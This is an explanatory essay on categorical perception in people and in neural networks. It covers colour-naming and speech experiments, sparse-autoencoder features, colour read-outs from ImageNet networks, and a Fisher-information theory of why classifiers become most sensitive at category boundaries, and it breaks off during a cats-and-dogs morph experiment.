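# Categorical perception in vision networks, and whether the boundaries it reveals are arbitrary

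## What would make a boundary on a continuous dimension non-arbitrary?

Categorical perception is the tendency to tell two stimuli apart more easily when they fall on either side of a category boundary than when they are equally far apart within one category. Alvin Liberman and colleagues demonstrated it for speech in 1957, using synthesised sounds that ran in even steps from "ba" to "da". American listeners told a "ba" from a "da" more easily than one "ba" from another, even when the physical difference was the same. Psychologists have since tested for it with musical intervals, rectangles of varying size, morphs between familiar faces (Kennedy into Clinton, for instance) and the colours between blue and green. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, review this work and look for the same effect in artificial neural networks.

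Hue and roundness vary continuously, but researchers who examine image-recognition networks speak of a "red" feature or a "round" feature as if red things and round things formed definite sets. The word "red" has to stop applying somewhere between red and orange, and it is hard to see what fixes that point other than the person drawing the line. Categorical perception suggests testing whether the network's own response changes faster at some points on the hue circle than at others. If it does, the locations of those points are facts about the network, and a researcher has a reason to draw boundaries there.

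### Networks and their features

An image network computes in layers of units called neurons. Its input is a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function (often replacing negative results with zero) and passes on the result, called its activation. A layer's response to an image is therefore a list of activations, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In a convolutional network, each early neuron computes from a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply at every position, so these neurons process a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

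Training sets the network's weights, usually on ImageNet, a large database of natural photographs that people have labelled. The network receives a photograph, and its last layer produces a score for each of 1,000 kinds of object. The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly so that the correct label scores higher next time. This procedure does not explicitly require the network to represent colours or curves. However, the labels are human words, even when the network takes in no text.

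Researchers call what they find inside such a network "features", but the word has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe an ideal ImageNet classifier in which each neuron would fire for only one visual property, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog snout. They consider three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any. In practice, most researchers in this area treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the neurons' activations. The further an image's activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Because this strength is a matter of degree, calling a feature "red" leaves open how much of it an image needs to count as red.

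A neuron or direction that responds to one thing is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. A stock example of polysemanticity, repeated in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), is a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The distinction is much less clear for red. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes five criteria in current use and argues that only two of them define monosemanticity: the unit must correspond to a single variable that plays a causal role in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain". Whether "red" is a single meaning or should be split into scarlet and crimson therefore depends on the grain someone chooses.

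### Why the cuts look arbitrary

The best-studied case is curve detection. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examines neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. To check one of these neurons, Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves, which he defined as more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. His labels matched the activations well, so the neuron does track something that people can recognise. But its response falls off smoothly as a curve rotates away from the preferred orientation, and in a series of drawings that ran from sharp angles to round arcs, each rounder stage could excite the neurons more strongly than the one before. Across the dataset, stronger activations become rarer, roughly exponentially, with no reported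 dip where a threshold might naturally go. The 45-degree boundary is a sensible convention that Cammarata chose.

The division of a continuous dimension into separate units may come from the analysis tool rather than the network. The most widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small extra network that re-describes each activation pattern as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. As the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out, much work with sparse autoencoders assumes that a person can interpret each item on the list in isolation. This assumption causes trouble for continuous quantities. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) returned to the InceptionV1 curves and found that a sparse autoencoder uses a separate item for each slice of orientation. When they let a single item occupy several dimensions, one item covered every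 orientation from 0 to 360 degrees as a connected loop. They conclude that the division into slices is "an artifact of the featurizer—not a property of the network".

Their tool assumes that concepts form connected low-dimensional shapes, so it is not very surprising when it returns one. On artificial data built from such shapes, it recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each shape's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for a standard sparse autoencoder, which shows that it works when the assumption is true.

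Colour behaves similarly, at least in language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1's activations for colours lie on a curved surface, where hue forms a circle and lightness is a further dimension. When they moved the activations gradually from one typical value of such a concept to another, the model's outputs also changed gradually. They also explain that two training runs of a sparse autoencoder can divide the same surface differently because many tilings reconstruct it equally well. The number of pieces also depends on how many features the autoencoder is allowed. Bricken and colleagues, working on a small language model, found one feature for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) when they allowed 512 features, and three when they allowed 4,096. They concede that the question of how many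 features is correct may not be well posed.

A continuous dimension could still have natural places to cut. A connected curve can be stretched in some parts and compressed in others, like a map that gives ten centimetres to one mile and two to the next. Whether the hue circle inside a network is evenly spaced is an empirical question, and whether the network shows categorical perception depends on the answer.

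### Two curves

The definition compares two measurements along one continuum. Identification measures which category an observer assigns to each stimulus, and discrimination measures whether the observer can tell two stimuli apart. Suppose an experimenter prepares seven patches in equal steps from green to blue. In the identification task, an observer calls each patch "green" or "blue". In the discrimination task, the observer sees two neighbouring patches and then a copy of one of them, and says which one it matches, so guessing gives 50 per cent correct. All the numbers below are made up.

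| Patch | Called "blue" | Told apart from the next patch | Same, for an observer who compares only names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (green end) | 1% | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 3% | 59% | 50% |
| 3 | 8% | 63% | 51% |
| 4 | 22% | 88% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 6 | 96% | 58% | 50% |
| 7 (blue end) | 99% | – | – |

The identification curve crosses 50 per cent about halfway between patches 4 and 5, and that crossing is the category boundary. The discrimination curve peaks at the same place. The observer tells patches 4 and 5 apart 88 per cent of the time and does far worse on every other pair, although the steps between patches are equal.

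The last column shows that naming alone can produce a small discrimination peak. An observer who remembers only the name each patch received, and guesses when both received the same name, is right with probability ½ + ½(*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the two patches' probabilities of being named "blue". For patches 4 and 5 that gives ½ + ½(0.58)², or 67 per cent. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) accordingly lists three components of the full effect: a sharp identification curve, a discrimination peak higher than identification alone would predict, and a greater distance between the internal representations of stimuli on opposite sides of the boundary.

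A sharp identification curve alone is weak evidence of categorical perception. Someone who decides to call people "tall" from 180 centimetres upwards will produce a perfect step at 180, but will judge heights no better there than at 170. If every entry in the third column of the table were 65 per cent, the observer would have colour names and a boundary between them, but no categorical perception. Researchers disagree about whether people show the pattern for colours.

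Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use distance in place of the discrimination test given to people, since a network cannot be asked whether two stimuli are the same. They present neighbouring stimuli from a continuum and measure the cosine distance between the resulting activations in a layer (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations). The larger the distance, the easier it is to tell the stimuli apart from that layer. This measure is useful for judging whether a boundary is arbitrary because, unlike identification, it does not require someone to supply a set of categories. It requires only the stimuli and a scale on which the steps count as equal, although a different scale can move or flatten a peak in distance.

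It also matters whether the network learned the categories from labels. If a network is trained on photographs labelled as dogs or cats, a peak halfway along a dog-to-cat morph mostly reflects those labels. Emergent boundaries are more interesting. These appear on dimensions for which the network received no category labels, such as hue in an object-recognition network.

### Asking a trained network about colour

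A network trained on objects has no outputs for colours, so researchers add some. De Vries and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, took ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its final layer of 1,000 object outputs with a new layer of between four and nine outputs. They trained this new layer, called a read-out, to sort pictures of a coloured word by the word's hue. They kept the earlier weights frozen, meaning unchanged from ImageNet training. This is essential because training those weights on the colour task might create categories that the original network did not have.

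The stimuli come from a standard description of colour on screens. In RGB, three numbers give the amounts of red, green and blue light in a pixel. HSV describes the same colours by hue (the position on a circle running from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red), saturation (how far the colour is from grey) and value (brightness). At maximum saturation and brightness, the hue circle runs along edges of the cube spanned by the three RGB numbers. Between red and yellow, for example, red stays at full strength while green rises from zero. This is convenient because the network takes RGB as input, but equal steps of HSV hue do not look equal to the human eye, and luminance also changes around the circle.

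### Read-out, invariance and discrimination

Three claims about such a network are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a read-out can sort its activations into colour categories, which is true of almost any network that registers hue. For example, an imaginary network might have two neurons whose activations are the cosine and sine of the hue angle, so that hues are evenly spaced around a circle. A read-out trained on six narrow bands of hue centred on 0, 60, 120 degrees and so on will divide the whole circle into six categories, with boundaries at 30, 90, 150 degrees and so on. These boundaries are the midpoints between the training bands, so both their positions and the number of categories come from the experimenter's choice of bands.

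Boundary invariance is the stronger claim that the boundaries stay in place when the experimenter shifts the training colours. It does not hold for the imaginary network, where moving every band by 20 degrees also moves every boundary by 20 degrees. In their main experiment, De Vries and colleagues tested for invariance by retraining the read-out many times with slightly shifted bands. They stacked the results with one row per read-out, so boundaries that follow the training colours show up as diagonal lines, and boundaries that come from the frozen network show up as vertical ones.

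Categorical perception in the strict sense also requires discrimination to peak at those boundaries. The imaginary network fails this test too, since two hues 10 degrees apart have a cosine distance of about 0.015 anywhere on the circle. In a real network, invariance and peaks will often occur together, because a read-out tends to place its boundary where the activations change fastest. But a few neurons may switch abruptly at some hue while hundreds of others change steadily. A read-out that relies on the few will then have a fixed boundary there, even though the distance measured over the whole layer may show hardly any peak. A peak can also arise with no boundary near it, for instance because luminance happens to change quickly over that part of the scale.

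So evidence for invariance supports categorical perception but doesn't measure it. De Vries and colleagues seem to have seen this gap, since they were wary of relying on one type of analysis and added a test derived from categorical perception. The test compares how fast a read-out learns to group colours that lie between two neighbouring boundaries with how fast it learns to group colours that a boundary separates. This is closer to the definition of categorical perception, but it still measures speed of learning rather than discrimination between neighbouring hues.

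### A fact about the network, or about the world?

If a network passes all of these tests at some point between green and blue, the boundary is not the researcher's invention, but this doesn't show that the world divides there. The spectrum has no gap between green and blue, and a network could acquire a boundary from the colours that happen to be common in its photographs, from the object categories that people chose to label, or from the way a camera turns light into three numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* reports a similar case outside vision, in which language models' representations are warped where a number gains a digit, as from 99 to 100. A boundary there would be a real property of the model, but it would reflect a convention for writing numbers rather than a division in quantity itself.

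Agreement between networks would be limited evidence that a boundary is not arbitrary. Bricken and colleagues compared features from two language models that differed only in their random initialization. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its closest counterpart in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. The researchers take this as evidence that features are more than by-products of the method that extracts them, but call it the most minimal kind of universality one could hope for, because both models had the same architecture and training data. Similarly, if ten networks trained on ImageNet place a hue boundary at the same point, their shared training data may explain the agreement.

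## Do people tell colours apart better at category boundaries?

In their 1957 experiment on speech, Liberman and his colleagues predicted how large the advantage at a boundary should be. If listeners hear only the phoneme (a unit of sound that distinguishes words, such as "b" or "d"), then how they name the sounds determines how well they can tell them apart. For two categories, the prediction comes from the formula used in the last column of the colour patch table above. Discrimination peaked at the boundaries, as predicted, but within a category listeners always did better than the formula predicted, so they must have heard some differences between sounds they gave the same name.

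*Moving away from deficiency models* gives the example of the delay between the release of a consonant and the start of voicing, which is around 0 milliseconds for "b" and around 60 for "p", with the boundary at about 20. It says that listeners tell a delay of 10 milliseconds from one of 30 quite well but do poorly with 40 and 60, although both pairs are 20 milliseconds apart. Consonants show this pattern more reliably than vowels, according to *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, and listeners can still pick up differences within a category under some conditions.

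### Colour names and reaction times

People rarely make mistakes with colours that differ visibly, so experimenters often measure reaction times instead of errors. Bornstein and Korda (1984) did this while people discriminated and matched hues within and between categories. *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search* (Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues, 2025) cites their work for the claim that hues with the same name look more alike. Reaction times alone can't establish that, since a person might see two differences equally well and still take longer to decide about one of them.

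If speakers of two languages see the same colours and only one group has a category boundary among them, uneven spacing of the colours cannot by itself explain why the groups differ. Russian speakers must distinguish lighter blues ("goluboy") from darker blues ("siniy"). In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) timed Russian and English speakers as they discriminated blues on both sides of that boundary. Russian speakers were faster when one colour was siniy and the other goluboy than when both had the same name. *On the Discrimination of Colors and the Non-universality of Basic Color Terms* (2015) recounts that this advantage was larger for harder discriminations and that English speakers showed none in any condition.

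Russian speakers might have this advantage because years of using two words have changed how they see blue, or because they use the words, perhaps silently, while they compare the colours. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* explains how a second task can separate these explanations. If people rely on the words during the comparison, a verbal task performed at the same time should reduce the advantage, and a non-verbal task should not. Verbal interference did disrupt the Russian speakers' advantage, and spatial interference left it in place. In an earlier memory experiment, described by Davidoff and Fagot in *Cross-species Assessment of the Linguistic Origins of Color Categories* (2010), both visual and verbal interference made people worse at recognising colours, but only verbal interference removed the difference between categories. The best-known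 result for colour is therefore much stronger evidence that names help people compare colours than that names have altered their vision.

### The Himba search experiment

The Himba of north-west Namibia speak Otjihimba, which had five basic colour terms when researchers collected naming data there in 2004. One of these terms covered both green and blue. Himba speakers showed categorical perception at the boundaries of their own terms but not between green and blue. Critics objected that the experiments relied on memory, and someone who has forgotten the exact shade can still remember its name.

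Otjihimba has since acquired a word for green, "grine", and Wakui and colleagues place its boundary with "burou" (roughly blue) where English speakers divide green from blue. The language still has no term for purple, so "serandu" (roughly red) meets burou in a region where English has purple, lilac and pink. This gave the researchers one boundary that both languages share and one that only Otjihimba has.

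They replaced the memory task with visual search. Each display held twelve coloured squares in a ring, eleven of them identical, and participants pressed a key to show whether the odd one was on the left or right. The two colours in a display belonged either to the same Otjihimba category or to different ones. The researchers equated the pairs using ΔE2000, a standard formula that estimates how different two colours look, in units of roughly the smallest difference people notice. The green–blue pairs differed by about 6 units and the serandu–burou pairs by about 9. Forty-three Himba speakers did both tasks, and separate groups of 28 and 43 English speakers did one each.

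| Search task | Participants | Colours in different Otjihimba categories | Colours in the same category | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green–blue | Himba and English speakers together | 900 ms | 1,014 ms | 114 ms |
| Serandu–burou | Himba speakers | 803 ms | 850 ms | 47 ms |
| Serandu–burou | English speakers | 550 ms | 566 ms | 16 ms |
| Serandu–burou, similar overall speeds | 9 Himba speakers | 601 ms | 636 ms | 35 ms |
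| Serandu–burou, similar overall speeds | 9 English speakers | 588 ms | 596 ms | 8 ms |

The serandu–burou task provides better evidence because English speakers serve as a control. Earlier naming data suggest that they would name the two colours in every pair differently, so the Otjihimba boundary should not affect them. But they were still 16 milliseconds slower on pairs that Himba speakers put in one category, perhaps because those pairs were slightly harder for everyone to see, despite the formula. Subtracting those 16 milliseconds from the Himba speakers' 47 leaves about 31 to attribute to their language. Himba speakers were also slower overall in this task, and slower people tend to show larger differences in milliseconds. When the researchers compared nine people from each group with overlapping speeds, the difference between the groups remained statistically significant, although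 eighteen people is a small sample.

The green–blue advantage is larger but harder to interpret. Both languages now have that boundary, so neither group is a control, and greater sensitivity of the eye in that region would produce the same result. An earlier experiment found no green–blue effect before the Himba acquired their new word, but it tested memory rather than search, so the two results are not directly comparable.

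### Why the size of the steps decides the outcome

Suppose an experimenter picks colours at equal intervals on a colour chart, but the chart's spacing is slightly wrong. The pair that crosses the green–blue boundary is three just noticeable differences (JNDs, the smallest differences an observer can reliably detect) apart, while the pairs within green and within blue are two apart. Observers will then tell the cross-boundary pair apart more easily even if they have no colour categories.

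Many experiments took their colours from the Munsell system, a set of samples designed to look evenly spaced, but critics have questioned its spacing of greens and blues. He, Witzel and colleagues (2014), in *Color categories only affect post-perceptual processes*, argue that unequal spacing confounds earlier claims about categories and perception. They separated their colours by equal numbers of just-noticeable differences (JNDs) and recorded event-related potentials, the small changes in scalp voltage after a stimulus. With the spacing equalised, they found category effects only in processing that comes after perception.

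If people's thresholds really are lower at a category boundary, that is a form of categorical perception, and this correction removes it by spacing the colours in JNDs. An experimenter therefore has to measure thresholds on some independent scale, then test separately whether categories have any further effect on equally discriminable colours. Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner did both in the most careful series of experiments on the question.

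In *Categorical sensitivity to color differences* (2013), Witzel and Gegenfurtner measured just-noticeable differences (JNDs) and colour categories around a hue circle at three levels of lightness. They used the Derrington–Krauskopf–Lennie (DKL) colour space, which is based on the physiology of the eye. The retina has three types of cone cell, sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Cells at the next stage compare the cones' signals, some long with medium and others short with the sum of the other two. DKL space uses these cone-opponent comparisons as its axes, so hue at constant luminance is an angle around a circle.

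Equal steps in DKL space are not equally visible. Hedjar, Toscani and Gegenfurtner, in *Importance of hue* (2025), found that JNDs in this space are larger for chroma (roughly, colourfulness) than for hue, especially among orangish colours. Witzel and Gegenfurtner therefore could not expect the same threshold at every hue. At the main lightness level, their JNDs roughly followed an ellipse, and they looked for places where thresholds fell below it. They found such dips at the blue–green and orange–pink boundaries, but at no other category boundary. Both dips also lined up with the cone-opponent axes, so the wiring of the eye could explain them without reference to categories. When the researchers lowered the lightness, the categories changed substantially but the JNDs did not change with them.

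Some evidence links thresholds more closely to how colours look. Danilova and Mollon (2012), in *Foveal color perception*, found the lowest thresholds near the line that separates reddish from greenish colours. This line passes through pure blue, white and pure yellow, so it is a boundary in how colours look rather than between names such as "green" and "blue". But a similar experiment found no improvement at the line between yellowish and bluish colours; thresholds were lowest where the ratio of long- to medium-wavelength cone signals matched that of the background. Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *Are red, yellow, green, and blue perceptual categories?*, only partly confirmed the hypothesis that sensitivity is lowest at the pure hues and highest at the transitions between them.

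The second test produced a clearer effect. In *Categorical facilitation with equally discriminable colors* (2015), Witzel and Gegenfurtner gave observers pairs of colours two JNDs apart and asked them to respond quickly. Response times and error rates were lowest for pairs around a category boundary and highest for pairs inside a category. Only inexperienced observers showed this pattern, not those who were used to judging tiny differences from time spent in JND experiments. *Categorical Perception for Red and Brown* (2016) also found faster and more accurate responses across the red–brown boundary, which the researchers consider hard to explain by low-level vision. They attribute the advantage to attention, suggesting that people notice the two colours have different names and use that fact.

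Witzel and Gegenfurtner also asked people how different the two colours in a pair looked. Across all their experiments, category effects were robust only when untrained participants had to tell colours apart quickly. If people saw colour differences more clearly at a boundary, practice should not remove that advantage, so the lack of a robust effect in trained observers is strong evidence against a perceptual explanation.

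Their experiments used small colour differences, however, and the effect may depend on the size of the difference. Li and Nagai (2024), in *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, tested seven observers with 32 hues of equal luminance. They measured discrimination thresholds, then showed three colours in a row and asked whether the left or the right pair differed more. From the answers they estimated how quickly apparent colour changes around the hue circle, separately for small and large differences. They divided these estimates by each hue's threshold sensitivity to cancel the uneven spacing of the scale. For large differences, the resulting sensitivity peaked at four of the six category boundaries: pink–orange, orange–yellow, yellow–green and green–blue.

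There was also a peak at the blue–purple boundary before the division, but it disappeared afterwards because the observers' thresholds were already low there. Li and Nagai could not tell whether the peak was an artefact of the colour scale or a category effect that the correction concealed. Results for small and large colour steps differed significantly at only two of 31 hue angles, but a model fitted to all the data gave category boundaries significantly more weight for large steps. Li and Nagai suggest that people find large colour differences hard to quantify and rely on categories instead.

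### Perception, memory or labelling?

Speech researchers have doubted categorical perception for longer. In *The myth of categorical perception*, McMurray (2022) writes that his field widely recognises it as an artefact of task demands. Researchers originally reasoned that people can discriminate sounds without naming them, so a discrimination peak must reveal how people hear. But listeners may name the sounds anyway, and a task that makes them compare a sound with one they remember encourages this.

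Schouten, Gerrits and van Hessen make this criticism more precise in *The end of categorical perception as we know it* (2003). They argue that how categorical perception appears depends heavily on bias in the discrimination task, meaning the listener's tendency to favour one response for reasons other than what they hear. When a task requires listeners to judge against a subjective criterion, they can use phoneme categories as that criterion. When Schouten and colleagues presented the same sounds in a task that left less room for bias, how well listeners told the sounds apart no longer followed how they classified them, and even the peak in discrimination at the category boundary disappeared.

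Identification tasks are open to a similar objection. A listener who hears a gradual change from "b" to "p" but must press one of two buttons may always choose the more likely sound, which makes their responses switch sharply from one to the other. *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* argues that the patterns usually taken as signs of categorical perception can arise from continuous perception.

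Category effects for colour may also depend on memory. *Population Code Dynamics in Categorical Perception* notes that people showed category effects when they compared a hue with one seen earlier, but that a later experiment found none when both hues were on the screen together. *Color categories and color appearance* (2011), by Webster and Kay, reports that the influence of categories may depend strongly on the task and the observer's strategy, and that individuals differ markedly in how categorical their responses are.

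Another reply is that the effects do depend on the task but are not therefore artefacts. On this view, people use their knowledge of categories to interpret an unreliable signal. Suppose that two categories of sound are centred at 0 and 10 on some scale, and that the variance within each category and the variance of the noise are both 4. To estimate the original sound, a listener should find the point halfway between the signal and each category's centre, then average the two points, weighted by how probable each category is given the signal. Signals of −1 and 1 then produce estimates about 1.0 apart. Signals of 4 and 6, which are equally far apart but on opposite sides of the boundary, produce estimates about 3.8 apart. If the noise variance is only 1, these distances become 1.6 and 3.1, so a clearer signal weakens the category effect.

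*A unified account of categorical effects in phonetic perception* (Kronrod, Coppess and Feldman, 2016) uses a model of this kind to explain both the strong effects in consonants and the weak ones in vowels. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* (Cibelli, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to the hypothesis that a person's language influences how they think and perceive. In the experiments it considers, people saw a colour briefly and then had to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when the two colours fell on either side of the green–blue boundary, and speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, did better at the boundaries of their own categories. If memory for the exact shade is uncertain, people will rely on the category. This would explain why the effects appear after a delay and fade when both colours are visible, and it means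 that they need not exist in the first stages of vision.

Wakui and colleagues defend a more perceptual interpretation of the Himba results. Participants could not know which colour would be the odd one out, so a name carried over from the previous display would not have helped them. If they had gradually learned to attend to colours near the boundary, the advantage should have changed between the first block of trials and the later ones, but it did not. The researchers also cite patients who cannot name colours but still show category effects. They acknowledge, however, that an odd-one-out task may itself prompt people to categorise, and that nobody knows why the effect appears reliably with eleven distractors but not in a design with three, where people were more accurate across a boundary only after hearing a colour name. Wakui and colleagues suggest that people can compare colours either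 perceptually or categorically, and that they usually do so categorically when searching for a clearly visible difference.

A computer model from January 2026 shows that learning names could, in principle, change representations as well as strategies. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares networks that simulate Russian and English speakers. The Russian networks placed shades of blue further apart than the English networks did, with mean dissimilarity scores of 11.9 and 7.9, while the scores for green were almost identical. Because these networks learned language, the result is not evidence about whether boundaries emerge without names. It also doesn't establish that the same change occurs in people.

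### What a network would have to match

Networks should be compared with people separately for small and large colour differences, because the human results are not the same for both. Near threshold, people's discrimination thresholds dip at two category boundaries at most, and the cone-opponent axes could explain both dips. A network whose representational distance peaked at every boundary, even for tiny steps, would therefore be more categorical than people are. If it had no peak between yellow and green for such steps, it would match people in that respect.

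Li and Nagai's results are the best comparison for larger steps. An experimenter could measure a network's distances for small and large hue differences and test whether the boundaries stand out more for the large ones. The steps would need to be equal on a scale chosen independently of the network. Spacing neighbouring colours equally far apart in the layer under study would remove that layer's peaks by construction, just as spacing colours in JNDs removes threshold effects.

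Tests of vision networks would also need to rule out a counterpart of the cone-opponent explanation. At fixed angles on the HSV hue circle, the red, green and blue inputs switch between rising, falling and staying constant, so a peak at one of those angles may come from the image format. Measuring the same distances in the raw pixels and in the untrained network would show how much of the peak came from training.

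The speeded effect is harder to reproduce in a network. A standard convolutional network has no reaction time, and a vision-only network has no colour names to attend to. If Witzel and Gegenfurtner are right about attention, a discrimination peak in such a network would be more like the perceptual effect researchers originally claimed for people than the effect they have reliably found. Finding no peak would be compatible with much of the human evidence.

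The positions of the boundaries are a firmer basis for comparing networks with people, because people divide hues into categories whether or not they tell colours apart better at the boundaries. A network could have the same number of boundaries as English but in the wrong places. Testing it at several levels of lightness would make the comparison more demanding, because people's categories shift substantially as colours darken, and the boundaries in a matching network should shift in the same directions.

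## Why would learning to classify stretch a network's representation at boundaries?

A network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs can represent most of them imprecisely and still classify them correctly. Suppose its neurons are noisy, so that the same picture produces slightly different activations each time. A small change in the activations makes an obvious dog look like a slightly different dog, which leaves the answer the same, but it can change the answer for a picture halfway between a dog and a cat. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal base their explanation of categorical perception on this difference. A network with limited precision makes fewer mistakes if it is most precise near the boundary, which means that its activations change more there with each small step in the stimulus.

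### The cost of an imprecise code

In Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's model, a stimulus varies along one dimension, x. A coding layer of many noisy neurons responds to it, and a decision layer uses those responses to estimate how probable each category is. The model scores the estimate by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Image classifiers are commonly trained to minimise cross-entropy. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that over a very large training set the model's score differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so the argument also applies to ordinary training.

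The score is the sum of two costs. The decoding cost arises when the decision layer makes poor use of the activations it receives. The coding cost is the information about the category that the stimulus carries but the activations lose, and no decision layer can recover it. When the coding layer has many neurons, the coding cost is approximately

coding cost = ½ × the average of F_cat(x) / F_code(x),

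where the average runs over the stimuli that the network meets.

F_cat and F_code are both Fisher informations, which measure how much a set of probabilities changes when x changes slightly. F_cat(x) is a sum over the categories, where each category contributes the squared rate at which its probability changes with x, divided by that probability. It depends only on the categories, not on the network. F_code(x) is the same calculation applied to the probabilities of the activation patterns that a stimulus can produce. It is large where a small step in x changes the activations by a lot compared with their noise.

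A stimulus therefore adds most to the loss where the probable category changes quickly (large F_cat) but the activations change slowly (small F_code). The network can reduce the loss only by raising F_code, and the same increase reduces it more where F_cat is large.

Psychologists use d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well an observer can tell two stimuli apart. For two stimuli a small distance δx apart, d′ = |δx|√F_code(x) if the observer makes the best possible use of the activations. If learning raises F_code near a category boundary, stimuli there become easier to tell apart, which is categorical perception.

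### A worked example

Suppose two equally common categories are normally distributed around −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 2. A stimulus at x belongs to the category centred on 2 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic curve, and the boundary is at 0. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). F_cat is the squared slope divided by each category's probability, summed over the two categories, which equals p(1 − p).

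| x | p | F_cat | d′ relative to the boundary, if F_code is proportional to F_cat | d′ relative to the boundary, if F_code is proportional to √F_cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

F_cat is about 14 times larger at the boundary than at x = 4. If F_code is proportional to F_cat, d′ is about 3.8 times larger at the boundary, because d′ is proportional to the square root of F_code.

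That proportionality is an assumption. It does not follow from the cost formula, because a network with no limit on F_code could keep reducing the cost by raising F_code everywhere. The best allocation therefore depends on what limits the code. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) derive it for several limits. If the limit applies to the total information that the activations carry about the stimulus, F_code should be proportional to F_cat. If it applies to the average of F_code, F_code should be proportional to the square root of F_cat, and the advantage at the boundary shrinks from 3.8 to 1.9.

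The second case is easy to check with two equally common stimuli, one at the boundary (x = 0) and one at x = 4, that share a total F_code of 200. An even split of 100 each gives a coding cost of about 0.00067. The square-root rule gives 158 to the boundary stimulus and 42 to the other, which reduces the coding cost by a quarter. Full proportionality would give them 187 and 13, and the coding cost would be exactly the same as for the even split because too little is left for the stimulus at x = 4. We can therefore be more confident in the theory's prediction of where a network should be most sensitive than in its prediction of how much more sensitive it should be there.

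In both cases, the limit applies to an average over the stimuli the network receives. A stimulus's frequency therefore affects the loss and the limit equally, and doesn't change the best allocation of sensitivity. It would change the allocation if the network had a fixed total sensitivity to spread over the whole range of x, with rare and common stimuli counting equally towards that total. The best allocation would then give common stimuli more sensitivity, and a peak on the hue circle might mean only that the colour there is common in photographs.

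### Morphs between digits

To test the theory, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal needed images that change gradually from one category to another. They began with MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short description and reconstructs the image from it, then used it to generate images from evenly spaced points between the descriptions of two digits, such as a 4 and a 9. These intermediate images look like plausible handwriting, whereas blending the digits pixel by pixel would just lay one over the other.

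They measured the cosine distance between activations for neighbouring images because F_code is hard to compute in a deep network. For small steps, this distance should grow roughly as F_code times the square of the step, whereas d′ depends on the square root of F_code. In the worked example, the distance would therefore be 14 times as large at the boundary as at x = 4, while d′ would be only 3.8 times as large. Peaks in a plot of distance thus make the improvement in discrimination look larger than it is.

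Before training, a network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) gave a fairly flat distance curve on a 16-image morph from 4 to 9. After training on all ten digits, the curve had a clear peak where the network's answer switched from 4 to 9, and the deeper layer was more categorical. The flat curve before training shows that the peak does not come from the images changing faster in the middle of the morph.

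They then generated 4,500 morphs between digits of different classes and kept 1,650. They dropped a morph if a third digit became plausible along the way, or if the switch between the two digits came too close to one end. They aligned the remaining morphs at the point where the network assigned the two digits equal probability. In a network with three hidden layers, the average distance peaked at that point in every layer, and the peak grew with depth. Because of the selection, this result describes clean transitions between easily confused digits, the case the theory covers.

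In their 2025 paper, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also checked whether cosine distance is a fair substitute for F_code. They added independent noise to each neuron in the last hidden layer, which let them calculate F_code by summing the neurons' contributions. Along a 31-image morph from 4 to 9, the curves for cosine distance and F_code were almost identical after rescaling. They found the same on a morph from 1 to 7 and in a deeper network with four hidden layers. All of these checks used handwritten digits and uncorrelated noise. With correlated noise, F_code is no longer a sum of each neuron's separate contribution, and whether cosine distance would still be a good substitute is unknown.

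### Cats, dogs and the depth of the layer

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a convolutional network on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, which it learned to classify with about 95 per cent accuracy. A separate image generator, trained on ImageNet, produced the morphs. Each series of morphs looped from one dog to a cat, to another cat, to another dog and back to the first dog. The steps from cat to cat and from dog to dog serve as a control, because they change the animal's appearance without crossing a category boundary.

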